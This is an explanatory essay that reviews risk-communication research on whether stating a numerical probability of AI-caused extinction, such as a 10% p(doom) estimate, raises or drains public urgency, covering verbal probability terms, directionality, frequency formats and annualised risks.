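# How putting a number on catastrophic risk affects public and policymaker urgency

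## The two claims and how they can be tested

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, researching how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of this happening within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and given much the same warning without a number.

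Risk communication researchers study how a figure like this affects the people who hear it, and the effect is not obvious. A percentage can make a vague fear concrete, but it can also make a frightening statement feel abstract, or go unnoticed beside the words "kill all humans". Anyone warning the public has to decide whether to give a number, and most of the evidence that could guide that decision comes from experiments on hazards other than AI.

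### A probability with no frequency behind it

A 10% chance of rain is based on past days with similar conditions, when it rained about one time in ten. No such record exists for human extinction, so Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief. AI researchers call their own estimates p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes as shorthand for a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10% to 20%. Scribner reports that Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such figures "is really just making a wild guess".

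Subjective probabilities can be reliable. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the standard reason for trusting a skilled forecaster who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17% is that the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. The usual method is to fix a definition, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is a poor tactic when the forecast is the death of all humans.

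In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to show how a single probability can hide how much is unknown. The reader has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of a star is one in three. But only one side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could. The gap between those last two figures is ignorance, which Lohn thinks dominates the question of AI catastrophe far more than randomness does. Two experts might both put the risk at 25%, for example, with very different amounts of evidence. One has weighed all the evidence and found that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other assigns a weight of 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to safety, and the remaining 0.996 to not knowing, which also gives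 25% because the ratio of catastrophe to safety is still one to three.

People also use the number for different events. Scribner writes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists time spans from 5–10 years to 80–200 years, as well as versions that apply only if somebody first builds human-level AI or superintelligence. A reader of King's essay replied with a short dialogue in which Alice says 90%, meaning that AI will probably take power away from humans. Bob thinks that outcome is even more likely than Alice does, but he says 5% because he means AI killing everyone. The date can matter as much as the definition. Harford cites a panel of AI forecasters that puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

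Estimates of extinction risk from AI can be inconsistent and vary widely even when the question is worded precisely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports AI researchers' answers to three versions of a question about extinction, with each researcher seeing only one. The median was 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and it was also 5% when the question set a limit of 100 years. It rose to 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, although this is one way the broader event could happen and so cannot be more likely. Researchers also disagreed with each other, and the middle 90% of their answers to the broad question ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).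 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median was 10% and whose answers varied about a fifth as much, so people who ask chatbots will probably get answers that agree more closely than researchers' do.

### What each claim predicts

The draining claim is that stating a numerical probability of catastrophe lowers urgency compared with a warning that has no number. King comes close to stating it, arguing that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone odd, and that they reject both when they hear them together. King would rather say "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* raised a different worry, that p(doom) leaves out what people do about the risk and so makes the risk seem fixed, which breeds fatalism. A commenter under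 *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)* avoids numbers in posts because, in their experience, about half of the replies will then be about the number. These are the impressions of people who argue about AI online (King labels the essay "complete speculation"), but they imply that if two groups receive the same warning and only one version includes "10%", the group given the number should be less worried, less inclined to put the problem first, or less willing to act.

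*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a conclusion that is easy to confuse with the draining claim, which concerns the form of the message. In its economic model, people who come to believe extinction is more likely also become more impatient, and therefore invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. This effect would follow from the belief itself, whether or not a number produced it.

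Anchoring is psychologists' term for the way a number people have just seen pulls their later estimates toward it. The anchoring claim is that a stated probability of catastrophe has this effect and so keeps people's concern higher. The claim has two parts, and either could be false. First, people told 10% should give estimates closer to 10% than people told 1% or given no number. Second, the higher estimates should make people more concerned.

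An anchor raises the estimates of listeners who start below it and lowers those of listeners who start above it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on the subject and found that the median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event began. Hubinger's figure would pull the typical AI researcher up from 5% and the typical member of that audience down. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly complains that ranges leave readers anchored to the lowest number. So anchoring can support high concern only among people who would otherwise have guessed lower, which probably describes much of the public but should not be taken for granted.

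The two claims could both be partly right, because a number could raise people's estimates of a risk and weaken their emotional response to it at the same time.

### What the number replaces

Both claims are comparisons, and much of the confusion about them comes from leaving the other half of the comparison unstated.

Nearly any warning should raise concern more than no warning would, because it brings extinction to mind. If a study finds that people are more worried after reading "10%" than after reading nothing, it has shown the effect of a warning without showing whether the number itself added anything.

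When a number is compared with a word, the result depends on which word is used. Grace and colleagues used a scale on which "unlikely" covered 10% to 40%, so Hubinger's threshold of 10% is at the bottom of that range. Yet a person who would dismiss a risk described as "unlikely" may well take it seriously when told the chance is one in ten.

The claim that a number drains urgency is most likely to hold when the comparison is a vivid warning with no number. "AI could kill us all" describes the outcome and leaves readers to imagine the probability. Adding "10%" gives them a probability and also brings to mind the 90% chance that the disaster won't happen.

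If one group reads a warning that puts the risk at, say, 10% and another reads one that puts it at 1%, comparing the groups tests whether people's estimates follow the figure. This comparison cannot test whether putting a number on the risk reduces urgency, because neither group reads a warning without a number.

Hubinger's post contained both the vivid sentence and the percentage, so the reaction alone cannot show which of them caused it. A number may also alarm people in a way that neither claim describes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders compare it with risks they know, and almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Someone who makes that comparison can be frightened by 10% without adopting it as their own estimate.

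### Four measures of urgency

"Urgency" covers four things that studies measure separately: how likely people think the catastrophe is, how worried they are, what priority they give it over other issues, and whether they support or take action.

In an invented case, Maria reads that the dam above her town has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. She had assumed about 1%, and now says 8%. Her worry rises from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale. She still ranks housing as the town's biggest problem, because the rent is due every month. She doesn't sign the petition for repairs, because she expects the council to ignore it. The message raised her worry and her estimate of the likelihood, but it didn't change the priority she gives the dam or lead her to act. A photograph of a flooded street might have doubled her worry without changing her 1% estimate.

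Real surveys show similar splits. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% of researchers called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in their field, yet respondents generally did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. A badly chosen question can also mix the measures. The same researchers rated how much "concern" eleven AI scenarios deserved, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating might mean respondents considered a scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, insist on separating likelihood from severity because people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, even though an improbable event of very high severity can be just as worrying.

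### Expected value as a benchmark

To say that a number "drains" urgency invites the question of how much urgency would be right. Expected value gives one answer. Multiply the probability of the loss by its size: 10% of about 8 billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths. In any actual future AI kills everyone or it does not; 800 million is the average over many imagined futures, one in ten of which ends in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same relationship in general terms, and it can be written

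E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

where E is the event, L is the loss (zero if the event does not occur), and E[L | E] is the average loss when it does. By this standard a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and should weigh a tenth as much as a 10% chance, while a 10% chance of losing everyone should weigh exactly as much as the certain death of 800 million people.

Not everyone accepts the standard. Some theories of rational choice let a person give extra weight to the worst outcome, which makes the gamble on extinction worse than the certain loss. Others let people disregard very small probabilities. Their defenders argue that otherwise a stranger could get anything from anyone by promising a large enough reward, however implausible the promise, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The figure of 800 million also leaves out everyone who would never be born. And if Lohn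 is right that p(doom) consists mostly of ignorance, multiplying it by a death toll makes the result look more precise than either factor is. The calculation is still useful as a benchmark for proportionate concern, though it does not describe how people think.

### Experiments, effect sizes and replication

The cleanest way to compare two messages is a survey experiment, in which researchers show participants different versions of a text and then ask them all the same questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports one with 111 AI experts. Survey software randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth, a magazine article about AI that avoided the subject of extinction, served as a baseline. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

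Random assignment is essential because, on average, it spreads other influences, such as age, politics and existing fears, evenly across the groups. Any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must then come from the text. Without random assignment, groups can differ from the start. The Harvard audience chose to attend, and their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. But random assignment can't show which difference between the texts had the effect, and Field's passages had different writers, arguments and moods. An experiment on the draining claim therefore needs two warnings that are identical except for the probability.

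Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which expresses how large a difference is. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the average answers to two of the extinction questions were 16.2% for AI advances in general and 19.4% for loss of control. The difference is 3.2 points and the standard deviation is about 24 points, so d is roughly 0.13. The survey also asked how far society should prioritize AI safety research, using two slightly different wordings. For that question d was −0.03, meaning the change of wording made no detectable difference.

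An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to detect a small effect (d = 0.2) four times out of five at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 111 experts, or about 28 per passage, Field's experiment could reliably detect only a d of around 0.75 or larger. If an experiment of that size finds no difference between two messages, a modest difference may still exist.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and find an effect that does not exist. At the same threshold, about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will come out positive, and journals have long preferred to publish positive results. Researchers can check for this error through replication, which means running a study again with new participants, preferably more of them and with the analysis fixed in advance. Changing the hazard or the number as well tests whether the finding applies more broadly,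 because people who are unconcerned about a 1% chance of a flood may be concerned about a 10% chance of extinction.

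## Stating a risk in words or in numbers

Instead of "10%", a speaker can use a verbal probability, a word or phrase such as "unlikely", "possible" or "a serious chance". Testing the claim that numbers drain urgency means comparing a number with whatever it replaces, which requires knowing what listeners take these phrases to mean. Psychologists have asked thousands of people, mostly about medicine, intelligence reports and climate change, and the answers vary more than speakers tend to expect.

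### Why two listeners hear different numbers

Most people can put a number on "likely" when asked. They can also give the lowest and highest numbers the word would fit, and these are often far apart. The research review *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) mentions physicians for whom "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points. Researchers record this vagueness by asking how well a word fits each probability from 0% to 100% and plotting the answers as a curve, called a membership function. One person's curve for "unlikely" might rise from a poor fit at 1% to a perfect fit at 20%, then fall to no fit by 60%.

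People also differ in the probabilities they attach to the same word. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one listener may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50% while another takes it to mean at least 75%. Interpretations of some phrases vary much more. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites numerical translations of "not certain" that ranged from 5% to 70%.

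Part of the difference comes from what listeners already believe. "Snow is likely" suggests a higher probability in January than in May, because people combine the word with their own sense of how often it snows. With human extinction, each listener has to rely on a hunch instead. Political views can also affect interpretation. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) describe an earlier survey in which people of different ideologies and parties read the same statements about the climate differently.

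"A serious chance" is ambiguous because "serious" could describe how likely the event is or how bad it would be. Teigen makes this point about "high risk", which can mean that harm is very likely, would be very severe, or both.

### The climate panel's list of words

Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed in the 1960s that intelligence analysts agree on what phrases expressing probability mean, and many organizations now publish lists that give each phrase a numerical range. Researchers have looked especially closely at the list used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's phrases as intended. They showed 223 volunteers from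 the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could open the official list with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

| Word | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
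|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers tend to interpret probability phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, and the error is largest at the low end, where a 10% risk falls. Without numbers, half of the readers took "very unlikely" to mean 33% or more. Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of interpretations outside the official range from 53% to 41%, while access to the list of official ranges helped only slightly.

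Double negatives in the experiment could have exaggerated the error. To get enough examples of the negative words, Budescu and colleagues rewrote some sentences, and three of the six ended up with double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. Readers who lost track of the negatives would have given numbers that were too high. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so the double negatives probably explain little of the result.

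The pattern also holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a study published in 2014 with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. People in every sample read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the numerical range always appeared with the word, their readings moved toward the official meaning, they told the words apart better, and speakers of different languages agreed more. The improvement was modest. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports average agreement with the official ranges of 27% when readers had a link to the list of ranges and 40% when the numbers were in the sentence. Readers with the link clicked on it only about one time in eight.

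Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the list that US intelligence agencies follow. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges together cover 19 points and share 10, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with a link to the list, 40% with a pop-up that showed the range, and 66% with the range in brackets after the word. Readers disagreed most about the negative words. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

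If readers won't learn the official meanings, an organization could adopt the meanings readers already use. Ho and colleagues built such a list from the answers of more than 300 Americans, setting the border between two neighboring words at the probability where both fit equally well. On this list "very unlikely" runs from 0% to 15% and "unlikely" from 15% to 40%. Among British and Australian readers of the climate sentences, the new ranges captured 50% and 45% of best estimates, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. Even the new ranges therefore missed about half of these estimates. Intelligence analysts also read such words loosely, although they use them as part of their work. The number that best matched "remote chance" was 23% on average for a group of Canadian analysts and 17% for a British group, both well above 10%.

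In the climate and intelligence experiments, the researchers asked readers what probability a sentence was meant to convey. A reader may understand that the climate panel means 90% and still believe the probability is 40%. The results show how accurately readers understood the intended probability, which is only the first step toward concern.

### Words that point toward the event and words that point away

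Translating a phrase into a number also loses the phrase's emphasis on either the event happening or its not happening. "There is a small chance of flooding" draws attention to the flood, while "flooding is unlikely" draws attention to its not happening, even if a listener would put both at 10%. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) calls this property directionality. Phrases that point toward the event are positive and phrases that point away from it are negative, whether or not the event is welcome.

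Researchers can detect a phrase's direction by asking people to continue a sentence after "because". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that people who read a negative phrase mostly gave reasons against the event ("It is far from the river"), while those who read a positive phrase conveying a similar probability mostly gave reasons for it ("It is close to the river"). Teigen also suggests, from informal observation, that "the probability is small" emphasizes the smallness more than "a small probability" does.

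A phrase's direction affects people's decisions as well as their thoughts. Teigen and Brun told participants about Marianne, a patient considering a controversial new treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it. Only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Among participants who saw a number instead, 58% were in favor.

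Warnings concern an uncertain harm rather than an uncertain benefit like Marianne's. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested harms in a role-playing experiment on climate risks. They compared the IPCC's mostly negative words for low and medium probabilities with positive words that conveyed similar probabilities. Participants who read the positive words made more cautious decisions and were less likely to skip a precaution that turned out to be necessary. But according to Dhami and Mandel, the positive words also led to more unnecessary precautions.

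Numbers also direct people's attention toward or away from an outcome, though less strongly than words do. When Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because", people gave reasons for success as often as reasons against it, and gave them more often as the number rose. For undesirable outcomes, reasons for the event outnumbered reasons against it at even lower probabilities. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore probably makes listeners think more about how it could happen than "unlikely" would. Hubinger's wording was "more than" 10%, which strengthens this effect. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests that too few came.

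Speakers also tend to choose a negative phrase to correct someone who has overstated the chances, and a positive one to correct someone who has understated them. A scientist who calls extinction "unlikely" may therefore seem to be telling worried people to calm down, even if the scientist's own estimate is 10%.

### What to call a 10% risk

Lists collected by Teigen, Ho and colleagues and Dhami and Mandel give very different words for the same probability.

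| Scale | Term for 10% | Range of the term |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "unlikely", on the border of "very unlikely" | 0–33% |
| NATO intelligence | "unlikely" | 10–40% |
| US intelligence agencies | "very unlikely" | 5–20% |
| UK Defence Intelligence, as of 2015 | none | 10% falls between "highly unlikely" (below 10%) and "unlikely" (15–20%) |
| List based on US readers' usage | "very unlikely" | 0–15% |
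| Calman's scale for medical risks | "high risk" | above 1% |
| European labels for drug side effects | "common" | up to 1 in 10 |

The climate and intelligence lists use a negative word for 10%, or have no word for it, while the medical scales use a word that points toward the harm. Someone who follows the IPCC's list and writes that AI is "unlikely" to kill everyone directs readers to reasons it won't, while someone who follows the medical scale and writes that AI poses a "high risk" of killing everyone directs them to reasons it might. "High risk" probably also makes readers overestimate the figure, because students and doctors in a study Teigen cites took it to mean about 40–50%. In the same study "low risk" meant 5–10%, so an AI company could call a 10% chance of extinction a "low risk" and be using the words as most people do.

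"A small chance" is probably the closest phrase to 10%, since it conveys a low probability while still focusing attention on the possibility that the event will happen. "A real possibility" has the same focus but gives little idea of how likely the event is.

### When the outcome is severe

Weber and Hilton reported in 1990 that the number people attach to a probability word depends partly on how bad the event is. Severe events also tend to be rarer, which lowers the numbers and makes the effect of severity hard to isolate. In 2011, Harris and Corner varied the severity of environmental risks without changing how common the events seemed. Their participants gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse.

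One explanation is that underestimating a disaster does more harm than overestimating it, so people cautiously choose a number near the top of the word's range. If this is right, "unlikely" should suggest a higher probability when it describes human extinction than when it describes rain.

Another explanation is that listeners correct for politeness. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients who often recognize the understatement and adjust for it. This correction makes sense when a speaker has a reason to spare the listener's feelings, but less so when an AI researcher posts a warning to strangers.

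Some evidence suggests that severity can also lower the probability listeners infer. Dhami and Mandel cite a study of conversations in which listeners inferred lower probabilities for severe events than for mild ones when speakers were being tactful. Patt and Schrag, cited by Budescu and colleagues, suspected that the public underestimates the probabilities in IPCC reports because people interpret probability words differently depending on severity. Listeners may discount warnings about disasters because they expect them to be exaggerated, and many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating. The effect of severity therefore probably depends on who is speaking and what the listener thinks the speaker wants.

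A vague outcome can also raise the number readers assign to a probability word. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher number when it referred to "the most extreme hot nights" than when it referred to a precise rise in sea level. They attribute this to the vagueness of the hot nights but acknowledge that a difference in severity could also explain it. "AI catastrophe" is both vague and severe, so either factor could affect the number readers assign.

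### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Experiments since the late 1980s have found that most speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words, while most listeners prefer numbers. Psychologists call this mismatch the preference paradox. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite an analysis of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of probabilistic forecasts used words. Words are quicker to produce, and they make it harder to show later that the forecaster was wrong.

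Some limits of the paradox bear on p(doom). Dhami and Mandel report that physicians prefer words less strongly when they describe a drug's more severe side effects, and that speakers use words mainly for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Almost all of AI researchers' uncertainty about extinction is of this kind, so those who volunteer a figure are unusual. Their listeners may also want the figure less than the paradox suggests, since Teigen notes that the preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely.

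Numbers may also make a risk seem fixed. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* reports three studies of implicit associations, in which people linked words with uncertainty that can change and numbers with uncertainty that cannot. This gives some support to the complaint that p(doom) makes people fatalistic. But the studies measured associations, and someone who associates percentages with fixed odds might still support a new law.

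Budescu and Ho and their colleagues recommend giving the word and the number together. Their experiments compared the combination with words alone but had no group that saw only numbers. Mandel and Irwin included such a group when they gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, half of whom might survive or die. The forecast used a word from NATO's list ("likely" or "unlikely"), the corresponding range (60–90% or 10–40%), or both. Among participants who had seen the full list, 40% of best estimates fell within the official range when the forecast used only the word. That share was 69% when the forecast used only the range, and adding the word did not raise it.

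Mandel and Irwin's results also help explain why readings drift toward the middle. In the group that saw only a word, the median reading was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 23% of this group answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw the word with its range and 3% of those who saw only the range. Many of them may have meant "I don't know". When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered within one percentage point of 50%, the medians for both words moved into the official ranges.

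Adding a word to a number can even mislead people. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people chose an outcome to match a phrase instead of translating the phrase into a number. They often used "unlikely" or "improbable" for things that never happen, such as an exam grade that no student has ever received. They still did this when the phrase was "unlikely (20% chance)" but not when it was "20% chance (unlikely)", apparently because people give most weight to whatever comes first. Mandel and Irwin also cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated side effects more when they read a label such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the number alone.

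### What follows for the draining claim

Suppose a warning that called extinction "unlikely" is changed to say it has a 10% chance. Readers may well judge extinction to be less likely than before, because many take "unlikely" to mean 20% or 30%, and some say 50%. Willingness to act should still rise, as support for the migraine treatment did, because "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that extinction won't happen and "10%" doesn't. A study could therefore find that the number reduced urgency if it measured only judged likelihood, or increased urgency if it measured only willingness to act.

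If the original warning spoke of "a small chance" or "some possibility", replacing those words with a number should instead reduce urgency. Dhami and Mandel report that people took more precautions after reading a positive phrase than after reading an equivalent number. This gives some experimental support to the claim that replacing such phrases with a number reduces urgency, at least as measured by caution.

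Adding a probability of 10% to the statement "AI could kill us all" clarifies how likely the speaker thinks this is, but the effect on urgency is harder to predict. The figure may reassure people who had imagined a 50% chance and alarm those who had imagined one in a million.

King proposes replacing p(doom) with "It's risky", which draws attention to the harm and sets no upper limit on its probability. A number is likely to seem weak by comparison, so the case for dropping it is strongest for writers who would use this kind of language instead. Scientists trained to write "unlikely" would probably give a stronger warning by stating 10%. Both predictions extrapolate from experiments on migraine treatment and climate hazards, where the stakes were far smaller than extinction.

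## Percentages, frequencies, odds and time spans

A 10% chance can also be written as 1 in 10, 100 in 1,000, or odds of 9 to 1 against, and a risk over ten years can be written as a smaller risk for each year. People do not always find equivalent versions equally alarming. The format can matter far more when researchers ask people for an estimate than when they give them one. In one survey, a new version of the question cut the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI by a factor of about 600,000.

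### Percentages and frequencies

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, while others read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one. Among those who read the percentage, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those who read the frequency.

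These clinicians judge such risks as part of their work, so they presumably knew that 20% and 20 out of 100 are the same. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke, and *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up study, also suggests that frequencies are easier to visualize. A clinician who reads "20 out of 100" can picture the twenty people who harm someone, rather than the one man a percentage describes, who will probably harm nobody.

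The risk of human extinction is harder to express as a frequency. A speaker could say that AI kills everyone in 10 out of 100 futures like ours, but nobody has seen those futures, and many listeners would find the sentence strange. A frequency also probably adds less here than it did to the description of Mr. Jones, because "AI could kill all humans" already evokes a frightening image.

Expressing a risk as a frequency doesn't always have a large effect, even when the hazard is familiar. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which people used weather forecasts to make decisions, such as whether to post a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when the forecast gave the chance of winds above that threshold. Matching the forecast to the decision mattered much more than the choice between a percentage and a frequency. In a later experiment,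 people understood the percentage better. But these studies measured errors and understanding, and a frequency could be more frightening without being clearer.

Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians who estimated the likelihood of violence on a frequency scale gave lower average estimates than those who used a probability scale. But when the estimates were the same, clinicians considered the patient a higher risk if the estimate came from the frequency scale.

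### Larger numbers for the same risk

People tend to judge a chance of 20 in 100 as greater than a chance of 2 in 10, an error psychologists call ratio bias. They focus on the first number and don't adjust enough for the second. *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes an example from a 1997 study by Yamagishi. Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is almost twice as high.

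Ratio bias can also change how much risk people accept. Bonner and Newell cite a 2006 study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, who asked people to choose between medical treatments that might kill them. When the risk was given as deaths per 100 patients, people accepted one treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death. When it was given as deaths per 1,000, they accepted the same treatment only up to 17.6%.

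Bonner and Newell then tested whether a larger number outweighs a shorter period. "100 people die from cancer every day" might sound more immediate than "36,500 people die from cancer every year", but the yearly number is larger. They asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death from 0 to 25, once with daily deaths and once with yearly deaths, a week apart and in either order. The average rating was 13.23 for the daily numbers and 14.53 for the yearly ones. The difference was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and 18 of the 48 students rated the daily numbers as riskier on average.

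An earlier study by Chandran and Menon found the opposite, that "every day" seemed riskier than "every year". Their messages said only that "a significant number of people" were affected, so readers may have guessed the number from the time period. The immediacy of "every day" may therefore help most in warnings that give no count.

Ratio bias also implies that "10 in 120" should seem more likely than "1 in 12". But Pighin and colleagues found that people judged risks more likely, and worried more, when they read them in the form "1 in X". *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014) reports five replications of this effect with large samples, three of which found no statistically significant difference. The effect is probably real but small. Larger numbers do not reliably make a risk seem greater, and a speaker choosing between "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" should not expect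 much difference.

### Risks per year and per decade

Most people treat the risk of a single car trip as negligible, and it is very small. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out in 1978 that a trip in the United States had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, those chances rise to about 1% for death and about 33% for a disabling injury. People who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered the risk of one trip.

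Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found a similar effect for floods. In two studies, people perceived more danger when given risk information for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years is about 26%. The 30-year risk is larger, so people are right to worry more about it. They are wrong to treat the 1% as a reason not to prepare when they expect to live in the house for 30 years.

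The same calculation works in reverse for a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. If the risk is 10%, the chance of surviving the decade is 90%. Let p be the chance of extinction in any one year, and assume it stays constant. Surviving the decade means surviving ten years in a row, so

(1 − p)^10 = 0.9

p = 1 − 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.0105

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years equals an annual risk of about 1.05%, or about 1 in 95. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low, because a 1% risk each year gives only a 9.6% risk over ten years. The monthly risk is about 1 in 1,140.

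If the seat belt and flood results apply to extinction, "about 1% a year" should cause less concern than "10% within ten years". The annual version also assumes that the risk is the same each year, but Hubinger gave only a figure for the whole decade. If AI became more dangerous as it became more capable, most of the risk could come late in the decade. For example, if the risk doubled every year and totaled 10%, it would be about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth.

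Extending the figure beyond ten years also requires assuming that the annual risk stays constant. At 1.05% a year, the total risk is 41% over 50 years and 57% over 80 years. A campaigner could use the 80-year figure to tell young people that AI will more likely than not kill them, but someone who estimates a 10% risk for the next decade may expect the risk to fall afterward, for instance because researchers learn to control AI.

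### Ways to state a 10% risk

The studies suggest how listeners might respond to different versions of the same ten-year risk.

| Form | Example | Likely concern compared with "a 10% chance within ten years" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "in 10 out of 100 futures like ours" | Higher, if listeners can picture the futures |
| Frequency with larger numbers | "in 1,000 out of 10,000 futures like ours" | Probably higher than with 10 out of 100 |
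| 1 in X | "a 1 in 10 chance within ten years" | Uncertain, though it may seem slightly greater than "10 in 100" |
| Annual percentage | "about a 1.05% chance each year" | Lower |
| Annual 1 in X | "about a 1 in 95 chance each year" | Probably lower |
| Lifetime percentage | "a 57% chance over 80 years" | Higher, but accurate only if the annual risk stays constant |

Readers can also misjudge which of two annual "1 in X" risks is larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a larger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. If one researcher put the annual risk at 1 in 95 and another put it at 1 in 50, some readers would probably think the first was more worried. The same review suggests giving a statistic in more than one format, for example "a 10% chance within ten years, or 1 in 10".

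A test of whether numbers reduce urgency could give different results depending on the format of the number. An experiment might find that adding "a 1% chance each year" to a warning makes people less concerned, while adding "a 10% chance within ten years" does not. The first result would show only that an annual percentage weakens the warning, not that numbers in general do.

### When the question asks for "1 in X"

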